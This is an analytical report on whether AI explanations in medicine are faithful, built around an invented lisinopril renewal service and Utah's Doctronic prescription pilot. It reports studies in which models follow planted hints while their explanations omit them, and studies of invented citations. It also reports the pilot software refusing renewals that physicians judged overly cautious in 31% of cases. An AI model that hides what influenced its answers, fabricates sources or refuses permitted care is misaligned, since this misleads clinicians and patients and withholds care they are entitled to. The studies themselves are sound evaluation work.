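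Deleting a fact can also create a new reason to refuse. A careful service would not renew lisinopril for someone with no potassium result, so it is better to replace the high result with a normal one than to delete it. Language models can also give different answers to the same input. If the service renews the man's unaltered prescription in three runs out of ten, a tester who changes one fact and runs the test once may mistake chance for an effect. Running both versions many times and comparing how often each leads to a refusal reduces this risk.

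### Results on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote words from the question. The researchers blacked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

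That figure probably understates how much the models used the facts they quoted. Exam questions often describe a disease through several signs, so a model can still recognise it when one is removed. The researchers also report that removing facts corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. This evidence is weaker because ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly, so its correction rate rests on only eight questions, and because overall accuracy fell slightly in all three models.

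The models did worse when the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, choosing that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The hint was close to an instruction, so it is not very surprising that the models followed it. The omissions are more troubling, because a clinician who read those explanations would have seen only medical reasons. A different cue, making option B the correct answer to every worked example, did not lead the models to favour B.

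For their other task, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 questions that members of the public had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. Neither group could see what had caused a reply, so these ratings cannot measure faithfulness.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, collected 50 answers to each version of a question to account for chance variation. They measured how far removing each fact changed a model's answers and how often its explanations cited that fact as an influence. They calculated the correlation between the two, where 1 would mean that the explanations cited the most influential facts most often. On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for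 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, and the estimates are imprecise.

One question was about the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. A clinician who used these explanations to check the recommendation would have rechecked her blood pressure and pulse instead of her mental state.

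Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 exam questions and found that only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add respectable-sounding medical reasons.

A less alarming explanation is that an easy question may contain several clues that are each sufficient, so a model's answer stays the same when any one of them is removed. When a model is unsure, almost any edit may change its answer. The removed concept is then scored as a cause of the answer, because the score is not adjusted for answers that would have changed anyway. This explanation fits two of the study's other findings, that scores were lower on easy questions and when a model gave the same answer every time. The study therefore gives good reason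 not to treat a correct answer as proof of a faithful rationale, but it does not establish that correct answers have less faithful ones.

It can also be hard to say what counts as removing a concept. In the study's worked example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Three of the five concepts it cited counted as causes, for a score of 0.6. But two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome itself and an underactive parathyroid gland, are conclusions drawn from the baby's signs, and it is unclear what the researchers deleted to test them.

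The same study casts doubt on using a second model to confirm the first one's answer. Two of the models, MiniMax and MedGemma, gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts. The true overlap may be higher if the comparison treated "high potassium" and "hyperkalaemia" as different concepts. Even so, a clinic should compare the models' reasons as well as their answers before it treats agreement as confirmation.

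### Influences that reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more room to mention what influenced them. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of misleading hint, such as a suggestion from the user or a claim about the model's own earlier answer. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored as high as 84% for acknowledging hints that had changed its answer. GPT-4o scored between 20% and 30%, although it was the most accurate of the seven models without hints. When the hint concerned the model's earlier answer, average scores fell below 10%.

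In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test outside medicine, with 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Hints pointing to a wrong answer changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key more often (79.4%) than a professor's opinion (53.9%) or their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%). In a clinic, a senior doctor's opinion or an earlier decision in the record is a far more likely influence than a stolen answer key.

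How often a model acknowledges hints depends heavily on the test. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. Young measured 74.8% for the same model, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the grading more generous.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers are shorter, which may explain some of the gap. But patients and most clinicians read only the final answer, so a service could produce a fairly faithful chain of thought and still send the man an unfaithful message. A developer who keeps the chain of thought should test the message separately.

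Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything that happened inside a model. They took rationales that didn't mention a hint and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers. With one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales would mention a professor's hint was close to 90%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in a data tag or a visual marker.

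This fairly corrects any claim that written reasoning plays no part in producing the answer. It is less reassuring to a patient, who gets only one rationale. An incomplete rationale misleads him as much as a false one if knowing about the omitted influence would change what he does next.

### Citations that do not support the claim

In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians described checking a model's references to reassure themselves about its answers.

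A cited reference may not exist. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of neurocritical care, more than half of the citations contained an error and more than a quarter matched no real publication. 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were invented. Many of these had believable authors, journals and page numbers, so readers had to search databases to catch them. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of citations on orthopaedic questions had fully correct publication details. Its researchers call this an upper limit on reliability because they did not check whether the publications supported the claims.

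*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, a project that compared chatbots' medical statements with the sources they cited. Sources with valid links did not always fully support the answers, even when the system had searched for documents before answering. The article distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the specific claim and whether it suits the reader's situation. If the lisinopril service cites a guideline for its limit of 5.5, the guideline must be real, recommend that limit for ACE inhibitors, and apply to a man at home rather than a patient in intensive care.

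A citation can pass all these checks without having influenced the decision. The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits an answer into single claims and links each one to a source document. The links make the answer much easier to check, but they are added outside the model's internal reasoning, so they justify the answer without explaining how the model reached it. To test for influence, a developer could give the service a copy of the guideline with the limit changed to 6.0. If the service still refuses the man at 5.8 and cites the guideline, something else determined the decision.

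### The case for a sound rationale written afterwards

Some ethicists think much of this testing is irrelevant. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, defend a design like Justifiable AI, in which a second algorithm produces arguments for the first one's recommendation. They compare it with software that identifies a bird as a Western Grebe and then points to its long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eyes. A birdwatcher can check those features without knowing how the software recognised the bird. They argue that a physician likewise needs good reasons for her decision but does not need to know how the algorithm works.

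They also expect the argument to help physicians catch errors, since an argument that a physician finds bad probably means the first algorithm has gone wrong. They concede that the algorithm will sometimes be right even then, because medicine cannot yet explain every treatment that works.

Much of this is persuasive for advice that a clinician checks before acting. Relying on the explanation to warn her of a wrong recommendation is less dependable, because it works only if wrong recommendations tend to produce bad arguments. A good writer can often find a respectable argument for a wrong answer, as the written explanations in the melanoma experiment showed.

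The defence also does not account for readers treating rationales as evidence of how the system will behave next time. A pharmacist who has read the rationale in the man's case will expect a refusal for the woman too, and may stop checking high potassium results herself. If the argument in the rationale played no part in the decision, she has no good grounds for doing either, even if the argument is sound.

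Muralidharan and colleagues supply a premise for this objection. They value medical understanding because it lets a physician give good advice in unexpected situations, and they warn that a black box may be reliable only in familiar ones. A sound post hoc argument improves the understanding of the physician who reads it, but it doesn't change how the software will decide the woman's case.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models' explanations are good evidence of their future behaviour. It gave 18 models cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. Other models then tried to predict how each would decide a case that differed in one or two facts, first without its explanation and then with it. The score was the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If the predictions were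 right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 6/20, or 30%.

The explanations improved predictions for every model, achieving between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. They helped most on diabetes and least on moral dilemmas. But in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

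The study also gives the defence some support. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. Predictions became only slightly worse, with the improvement for the GPT-5 family falling from 35.9% to 31.7%. Much of a rationale's predictive value therefore seems to come from sensible reasoning about the case, which an outside model can supply. That may be enough for a rough idea of what a system will do, but a pharmacist deciding whether she can stop checking for dangerous potassium levels needs more, because the rare misleading explanations are the ones that could hurt someone. The researchers make a similar point about settings that need worst-case guarantees.

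The predictors in this study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also used human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

A clinic can test the reason more directly by asking what would have changed the decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats answering this as a separate ability from citing facts that support the current answer. If the service reports that it would have renewed the lisinopril at 5.5 or below, a tester can enter 5.4 and check whether it does. The man also learns from the answer what result he needs.

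Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by not letting the language model decide. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code, and a computer runs the code to get the answer. A renewal service could use a model to find the potassium result in the record. A fixed rule would then compare the result with the limit, and the service would fill in a template saying which rule applied. The model might still find the wrong result, but the message would include the number and its date, so the man could notice the mistake. This approach does not work for decisions that nobody can reduce to rules, such as whether Alice should have chemotherapy before her grandchild is born.

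### The comparison with doctors

Doctors do not always know their real reasons either. In a study reported in Nisbett and Wilson's classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer a likely cause from common beliefs instead of observing their own thinking. Such reports are correct when the real cause is also the obvious one, and an outsider could often guess just as accurately. Models' small advantage in explaining their own answers fits this pattern.

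Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to report. A doctor who refuses to prescribe lisinopril at a potassium of 5.8 is applying something she learned, so her account may well be more accurate than theirs. But people in medicine rarely check whether such accounts are accurate. According to Jiang and colleagues, the tools that medical schools use to assess reasoning are generally based on the assumption that what trainees write or say is a meaningful account of how they thought. One widely used tool scores how well a note explains the reasoning, but doesn't test whether that reasoning led to the decision. Since doctors aren't given such a test, it would be unfair to reject software for failing it.

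There are still reasons to ask more of the software than of a doctor. A doctor who tells a patient that she refused to renew his prescription because of his potassium level will probably remember that reason and may feel bound to treat the next patient the same way. Her colleagues can also hold her to it. A language model that writes a rationale for one case may have no record of it when it decides the next. A hidden influence on a renewal service's decisions also affects everyone who uses the service, rather than one doctor's patients. Colleagues have some idea of what sways doctors, such as tiredness or a persuasive patient, but few would think to check whether a model's decision depended on the wording of a nurse's note.

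Software is also much easier to test than a doctor. A doctor who sees the same patient record twenty times, with one fact changed each time, will soon realise what the researchers are doing, but a developer can run thousands of altered records through the renewal service in separate sessions, so that no run can influence another. The clinic should ask for the results before it lets patients and staff rely on the stated reasons, and again whenever the developer changes the model.

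## Reasons for actions that no clinician approved

Even if those test results show that the lisinopril service reports its real reasons, the man reads them after the refusal has taken effect. A clinician who sees a bad reason beside a recommendation can reject the recommendation. When software acts alone, a bad reason can only help someone notice the mistake and reverse it. A clinician can reverse a refusal the next morning, but a pharmacy may hand over 90 days of tablets before anyone reads why the service renewed the prescription.

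No professional has adopted the reasons as her own, either. A doctor who refuses a renewal on a program's advice has to answer for it to the patient and, if necessary, to her licensing board. The man can ask the clinic's receptionist why the service turned him down, but the receptionist can only read him the same message.

The people who run the service therefore have to justify both the action, refusing this man lisinopril today, and the policy of letting software refuse and renew prescriptions without asking a clinician each time. A sensible policy can still lead to a wrong action, as it would if the man's blood sample was faulty. A clinic that recklessly switched on an untested language model might refuse the same man correctly, but it would still have no good reason to let the model handle the next request. The man can contest the action with a newer blood result, but to contest the policy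 he would have to know how the service performs across many patients, how renewals worked before, and who decided to change them.

### Recording what software may do

Liu and Liu's five-level scale, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, applies to single actions, so the man's one request involves several levels. Telling him what potassium does is information (A0), and suggesting a repeat test to the clinician is advice (A1). Filling in a week's supply of tablets for the clinician to sign would be A2, provided she looked at his record first, because her authorisation has to be informed and specific to the case. Withholding his lisinopril is A3, and so is renewing the prescription of the woman whose potassium is 6.2. Neither is A4, because the service decides each request under fixed limits and does not go on to manage anyone's blood pressure.

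Liu and Liu propose two records for software with this kind of authority. An automation scope of practice sets out what the software may do and under what conditions, much like the rules for a nurse or pharmacist. An autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from the place where the software works and to the risks that remain. For the lisinopril service, the two records might include these invented entries.

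| Action | Scope of practice | Evidence in the safety case | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew lisinopril | Allowed for adults on a stable dose whose potassium was 5.5 or below in the past six months | Two clinicians reviewed 3,000 of the clinic's past renewals and objected to six | A newer result at another hospital may be missing |
| Withhold lisinopril | Allowed if a clinician can answer the referral within one working day | Clinicians answered 98% of last month's referrals in time | The patient may run out of tablets |
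| Change a dose or stop spironolactone | Not allowed | Not needed | A clinician may be slow to make the change |

The clinic has to keep justifying its policy, as the second row shows. If two clinicians fall ill and referrals start to take four days, refusing the man may no longer be safe, although neither the software nor his potassium has changed. Liu and Liu would have the service withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justify it no longer hold. Here it could drop to A2 and prepare short supplies for a clinician to sign. Liu and Liu have applied their scale to documented and hypothetical systems, but acknowledge that this does not establish that delegating any of these actions is safe. They also want independent researchers to find out whether different people would assign the same levels, and how much work the records would take.

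### The prescription pilot in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to request prescription renewals from Doctronic, a company whose chatbot also gives general health information. State regulators agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company while its software authorises renewals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

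A patient proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether he has had any blood tests that were due. If the software determines that the renewal is appropriate under clinical guidelines, it can send a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription to a pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

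The original list has about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, statins, inhalers and contraceptives. It also includes both of the man's drugs, lisinopril and spironolactone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But doctors ordinarily check potassium and kidney function in patients who take either lisinopril or spironolactone.

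According to the same memorandum, a Surescripts record shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled but does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on this problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A real patient with a potassium level of 5.8 who had not heard about the result could therefore answer every question honestly and get his tablets.

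The state considered requiring the company to obtain each patient's health record or give the patient a free video appointment. It recommended a weaker rule, under which the software would urge patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they declined. It reasoned that a strict requirement would add only modest safety, because the list already left out the drugs for which health records matter most. It added that several established ways of renewing prescriptions rely on similarly limited information, and that the pilot would produce useful data. A strict requirement would also have reduced access, since by one estimate about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also proposed stricter rules for some riskier drugs. Patients on chlorthalidone, another blood pressure drug, would need a blood test that includes potassium within 30 days of the first refill,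 but the proposal has no such rule for lisinopril or spironolactone.

### Who reviews the renewals

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Later accounts differ on the details. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the first 250 reviews apply to each class of drug, which would delay the second phase considerably. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the original plan called for physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. Either account may reflect a change, because the agreement allows the state to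 amend the plan in writing.

Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before the pharmacy received it. That put the pilot at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, and it would reach A3 when the second phase began.

The software has to refer a request to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, symptoms suggest that the drug is causing harm, or a newer prescription has a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

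Before the conversation about the drug begins, the company must tell patients its name and contact details, that they are dealing with generative AI, how their data will be used, and how to complain to the state. They must also receive notice of the programme and consent to take part. None of these disclosures includes the reasons for a decision. The company promises to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, but the agreement exempts its software from the usual duty to give telehealth patients their medical records. A state auditor might therefore learn why the software refused a patient even if the patient never does.

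Pharmacists learn that a renewal came from an AI system, but the prescription can still carry a physician's name. The agreement protects a physician whose only role in the renewal is to be the named prescriber. HealthDay reports that the acne prescriptions from Nolla Health's pilot in Utah also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. A patient reading the label would naturally assume that this clinician had considered his case and could explain the prescription.

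### What the pilot's figures cover

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The company has publicised the 97% figure, but this way of counting can only raise the rate of agreement. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had doubts about, and could change a disagreement to an agreement. Nobody describes a second review of the renewals that the first physician accepted, which might have changed some agreements to disagreements. The 91% figure is the better guide to how often one doctor, reading what the software had gathered, would have made the same decision. Even that doctor relied mostly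 on the software's account of the case, so she could not have considered a blood result that neither she nor the software had.

Physicians agreed with 69% of the software's refusals on clinical grounds and considered the other 31% overly cautious. This amounts to about two renewals that neither physician supported and up to nine needless referrals per 100 requests.

Later figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, people made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. This is far below the 72% that the software recommended for renewal earlier, so the two figures probably count different things. Many requests may have ended before the software reached a decision,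 for example because the drug was not on the list. "Completed" also does not necessarily mean that no physician was involved, given how long the first phase lasted.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the software and there was a safety concern. The company reports no adverse events, but it might not know of one, because a patient whose potassium rose dangerously could go to a hospital whose staff didn't know about the pilot. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the health law scholar Michelle Mello criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results.

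### Critics of the pilot and the replies

Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh raised clinical and legal objections in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gerke explains them in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. The three want clinicians to stay involved because people's health changes between renewals. They also doubt how much the pilot can help people who don't take their medicines, because cost, side effects and complicated instructions keep many from taking drugs they could easily renew.

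They argue that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. If the software is a medical device, it would typically need FDA review before patients used it, even in a pilot. Federal law also requires a prescriber to authorise refills, and defines a prescriber as a practitioner "licensed by law", which Gerke takes to mean a human clinician. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that its sponsors did not think the law already allowed it.

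The state and the company replied mainly to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had raised similar clinical concerns. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on 20 April calling on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They added that later phases would begin only if the earlier ones proved safe, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. The company made much the same points in its statement in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

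This is a fair answer about the first phase, but it does not settle whether the software should later act alone, which is the critics' main objection. The state's better argument for letting it do so, made in its memorandum, is that ordinary renewals often involve little thought. Covering doctors approve them in batches, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without reaching the prescriber. If the alternative to software is a doctor who signs without opening the record, requiring the signature protects nobody. But the state concedes in the memorandum that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

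Neither reply settles whether the company needs federal permission. The agreement makes the company responsible for getting any it needs. Company executives would not tell an interviewer whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). For now, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

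Utah approved three more clinical pilots in October 2026. One of them, August AI, will also handle refills. It screens patients for suicidal thoughts as well as drug interactions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. For the acne pilot, the licensing board chose the physician who will oversee the reviews. Both arrangements make it easier to find out who allowed the software to act alone.

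### Insulin pumps that act every few minutes

For years, automated insulin delivery systems have adjusted doses without a clinician approving each change. A sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump raises, lowers or pauses the insulin. The system can make up to 288 decisions a day, and a written reason for each would be of little use because a new reading would supersede it within minutes.

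Users see their current glucose instead, with an arrow showing whether it is rising or falling, a graph of the past few hours and usually an estimate of how much insulin is still active. The display also shows whether the automation is running. An alarm sounds if glucose is dangerously low or the sensor fails. The system stores readings and doses, and the user and a clinician can review several weeks of them together. If glucose keeps falling at three in the morning, they can change a setting without asking why the pump gave any particular dose.

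This works because the user can see the result of a bad decision and respond, for example by eating sugar or turning off the automation. Most users also help control their insulin by entering meals into the pump. The clinician and user chose the system and its settings beforehand, so most of the justification is for that choice rather than for individual actions. Users still need a specific reason when something unusual happens. If a pump stops delivering insulin, it has to show whether the cause is low glucose or a blocked tube, because the remedies are different.

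A renewal gives the patient no such feedback and happens only a few times a year. Giving a reason for each decision adds little burden at that rate, and the reason may be the patient's only chance to notice a mistake.

### Why an honest account is hard to give

The risk limit above which software refers a patient to a clinician depends on money as well as medicine. A service that wants to keep total costs down should refer a patient when p × M is greater than R, where p is the probability that a renewal would be a mistake, M is the cost of such a mistake, including harm, and R is the cost of a referral. The limit is therefore R/M. If M is $10,000 and R is $50, the service refers everyone whose risk is above 0.5%. If the clinic then loses staff and each referral costs $200, the limit rises to 2%. A patient with a 1% risk would have seen a clinician under the first limit but gets his tablets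 without seeing one under the second. Telling him that his risk was "acceptable" would be true, but it would conceal that the limit rose because referrals became more expensive.

Doctronic's prices could create such pressure. It charges $4 for a renewal and, according to Medical Economics, can send patients to a free video visit if the software does not clear their requests. Its proposal to the state lists the normal price of a visit as $39, so each needless referral gives away a visit that the company might have sold. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. There is a medical case for doing so, since physicians considered 31% of the refusals too cautious. Nobody has shown that cost influenced the company's limits. But a patient who got a renewal after such a change could not tell whether the company had made it for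 medical or financial reasons.

Reasons are also difficult to report when several programs contribute to a decision. Doctronic advertises a health platform with more than 100 specialised AI agents in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026). In a simpler invented service, one program reads the pill bottle, another checks for drug interactions and a third scores the patient's answers. Each adds points for concern, and the service refers anyone with more than 10. The man gets 4 points for a blurred label, 4 for spironolactone and 4 for a late request. No single item is enough for a referral, and removing any one would have led to a renewal. If another program then writes the message with access only to the interaction check, the message will give spironolactone as the reason. A log of all three scores would allow an accurate message, although a score from a language model would again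 raise the question of faithfulness.

Facts that nobody checked are easier to overlook because a program that lists its reasons includes only the information it used, so a missing blood test won't appear. The developer has to list what a careful clinician would have wanted to know and have the service report which of those items it lacked.

Developers may not want to report gaps, because admitting to them invites complaints and may send patients to a competitor. Yet companies often admit to every possible gap at once in the legal terms on their websites. Utah's memorandum found that Doctronic's terms denied liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot. A patient can act on the information that the service has not seen his latest blood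 test, but not on a general warning that software makes mistakes.

### An honest message about the refusal

If the lisinopril service used the fixed potassium limit, an honest message to the man might read:

> We have not renewed your lisinopril. Software made this decision, and no clinician has reviewed it yet. Your potassium was 5.8 on 3 November, and the software does not renew this medicine when potassium is above 5.5, because high potassium can disturb the heartbeat. The result may be wrong or out of date. The software did not check whether the blood sample was faulty, whether another clinic has tested you since, or whether you use supplements or salt substitutes. A clinician will call you by 5 pm tomorrow. Ask a pharmacist today whether to keep taking your lisinopril and spironolactone. If you will run out before the call, phone us now, because a clinician can give you a short supply.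 The software cannot do this, partly because the follow-up calls would have cost us too much. You can reply to this message to object, send a newer result or have a person decide sooner. Dr Lewis, our medical director, authorised the software to refuse renewals without asking a clinician first, and is responsible for that decision. You can complain to her or to the state regulator at the numbers below. If you faint, feel very weak or notice an irregular heartbeat, get emergency help.

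The sentence about cost concerns the short supply because that is the commercial choice that affects him. The clinic might also have set its limit at 5.5 instead of 5.3, the top of the normal range, to save clinicians' time. This makes no difference to a man at 5.8, whom either limit would stop. It does matter to a patient at 5.4, whose message could read:

> Our software has renewed your lisinopril for 30 days. Your potassium was 5.4 on 10 November, slightly above the normal limit of 5.3. We ask a clinician to check only results above 5.5, partly because we do not have enough clinicians to check the rest. You can reply if you would like a clinician to check your result, or if you have had a newer test.

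Services have less reason to send this second kind of message, since people seldom complain about getting what they asked for. But this kind matters more, because mistaken approvals are more dangerous than mistaken refusals.

### Whether candour would burden or frighten patients

The message to the man is more than twice as long as the shortest adequate one, and he may stop reading before he reaches the advice about his tablets. That is a good reason to shorten it, but not to cut details because they embarrass the clinic. Dr Lewis's name won't change what the man does today, so it could go behind a link. The possibility of a newer or faulty result has to stay in the main text, because he may be the only person who knows about another test.

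A more serious objection is that these disclosures may frighten patients. A man who reads that no clinician has seen his case may lose confidence in the clinic, and a warning about his heartbeat may send him to an emergency department with harmless palpitations. The clinic can avoid some of this harm by naming the symptoms that matter and giving a time for the call, which should leave him less to imagine. The warning has to stay, because a potassium of 5.8 could be dangerous. If he learns that software made the decision and would rather have a clinician make it, the clinic should treat that preference as reasonable. Patients in Utah have the right to ask for a physician, but they can use it only if they understand that one may not be involved.

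Candour about missing checks can also shift work onto the patient. A patient who is told that nobody checked whether he uses salt substitutes has to work out for himself whether they matter. A developer might also add such statements to avoid blame instead of making the service check. If the patient can supply the missing fact, the service should ask for it before it acts. The message then needs to mention only what remains unknown.

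A clinic can test how much candour helps by randomly assigning patients to a fuller or shorter message. It should count how many people ask for help before their tablets run out, how many report newer results and how many seek emergency care unnecessarily.

Asking the patient a question before renewing a prescription may do more good than sending a long message afterwards. If the service had asked the woman for the date and result of her last potassium test, she might have answered 6.2, and it could have sent her to a clinician that day. If she had not known, it could have looked for the result or ordered a test before renewing the drug.
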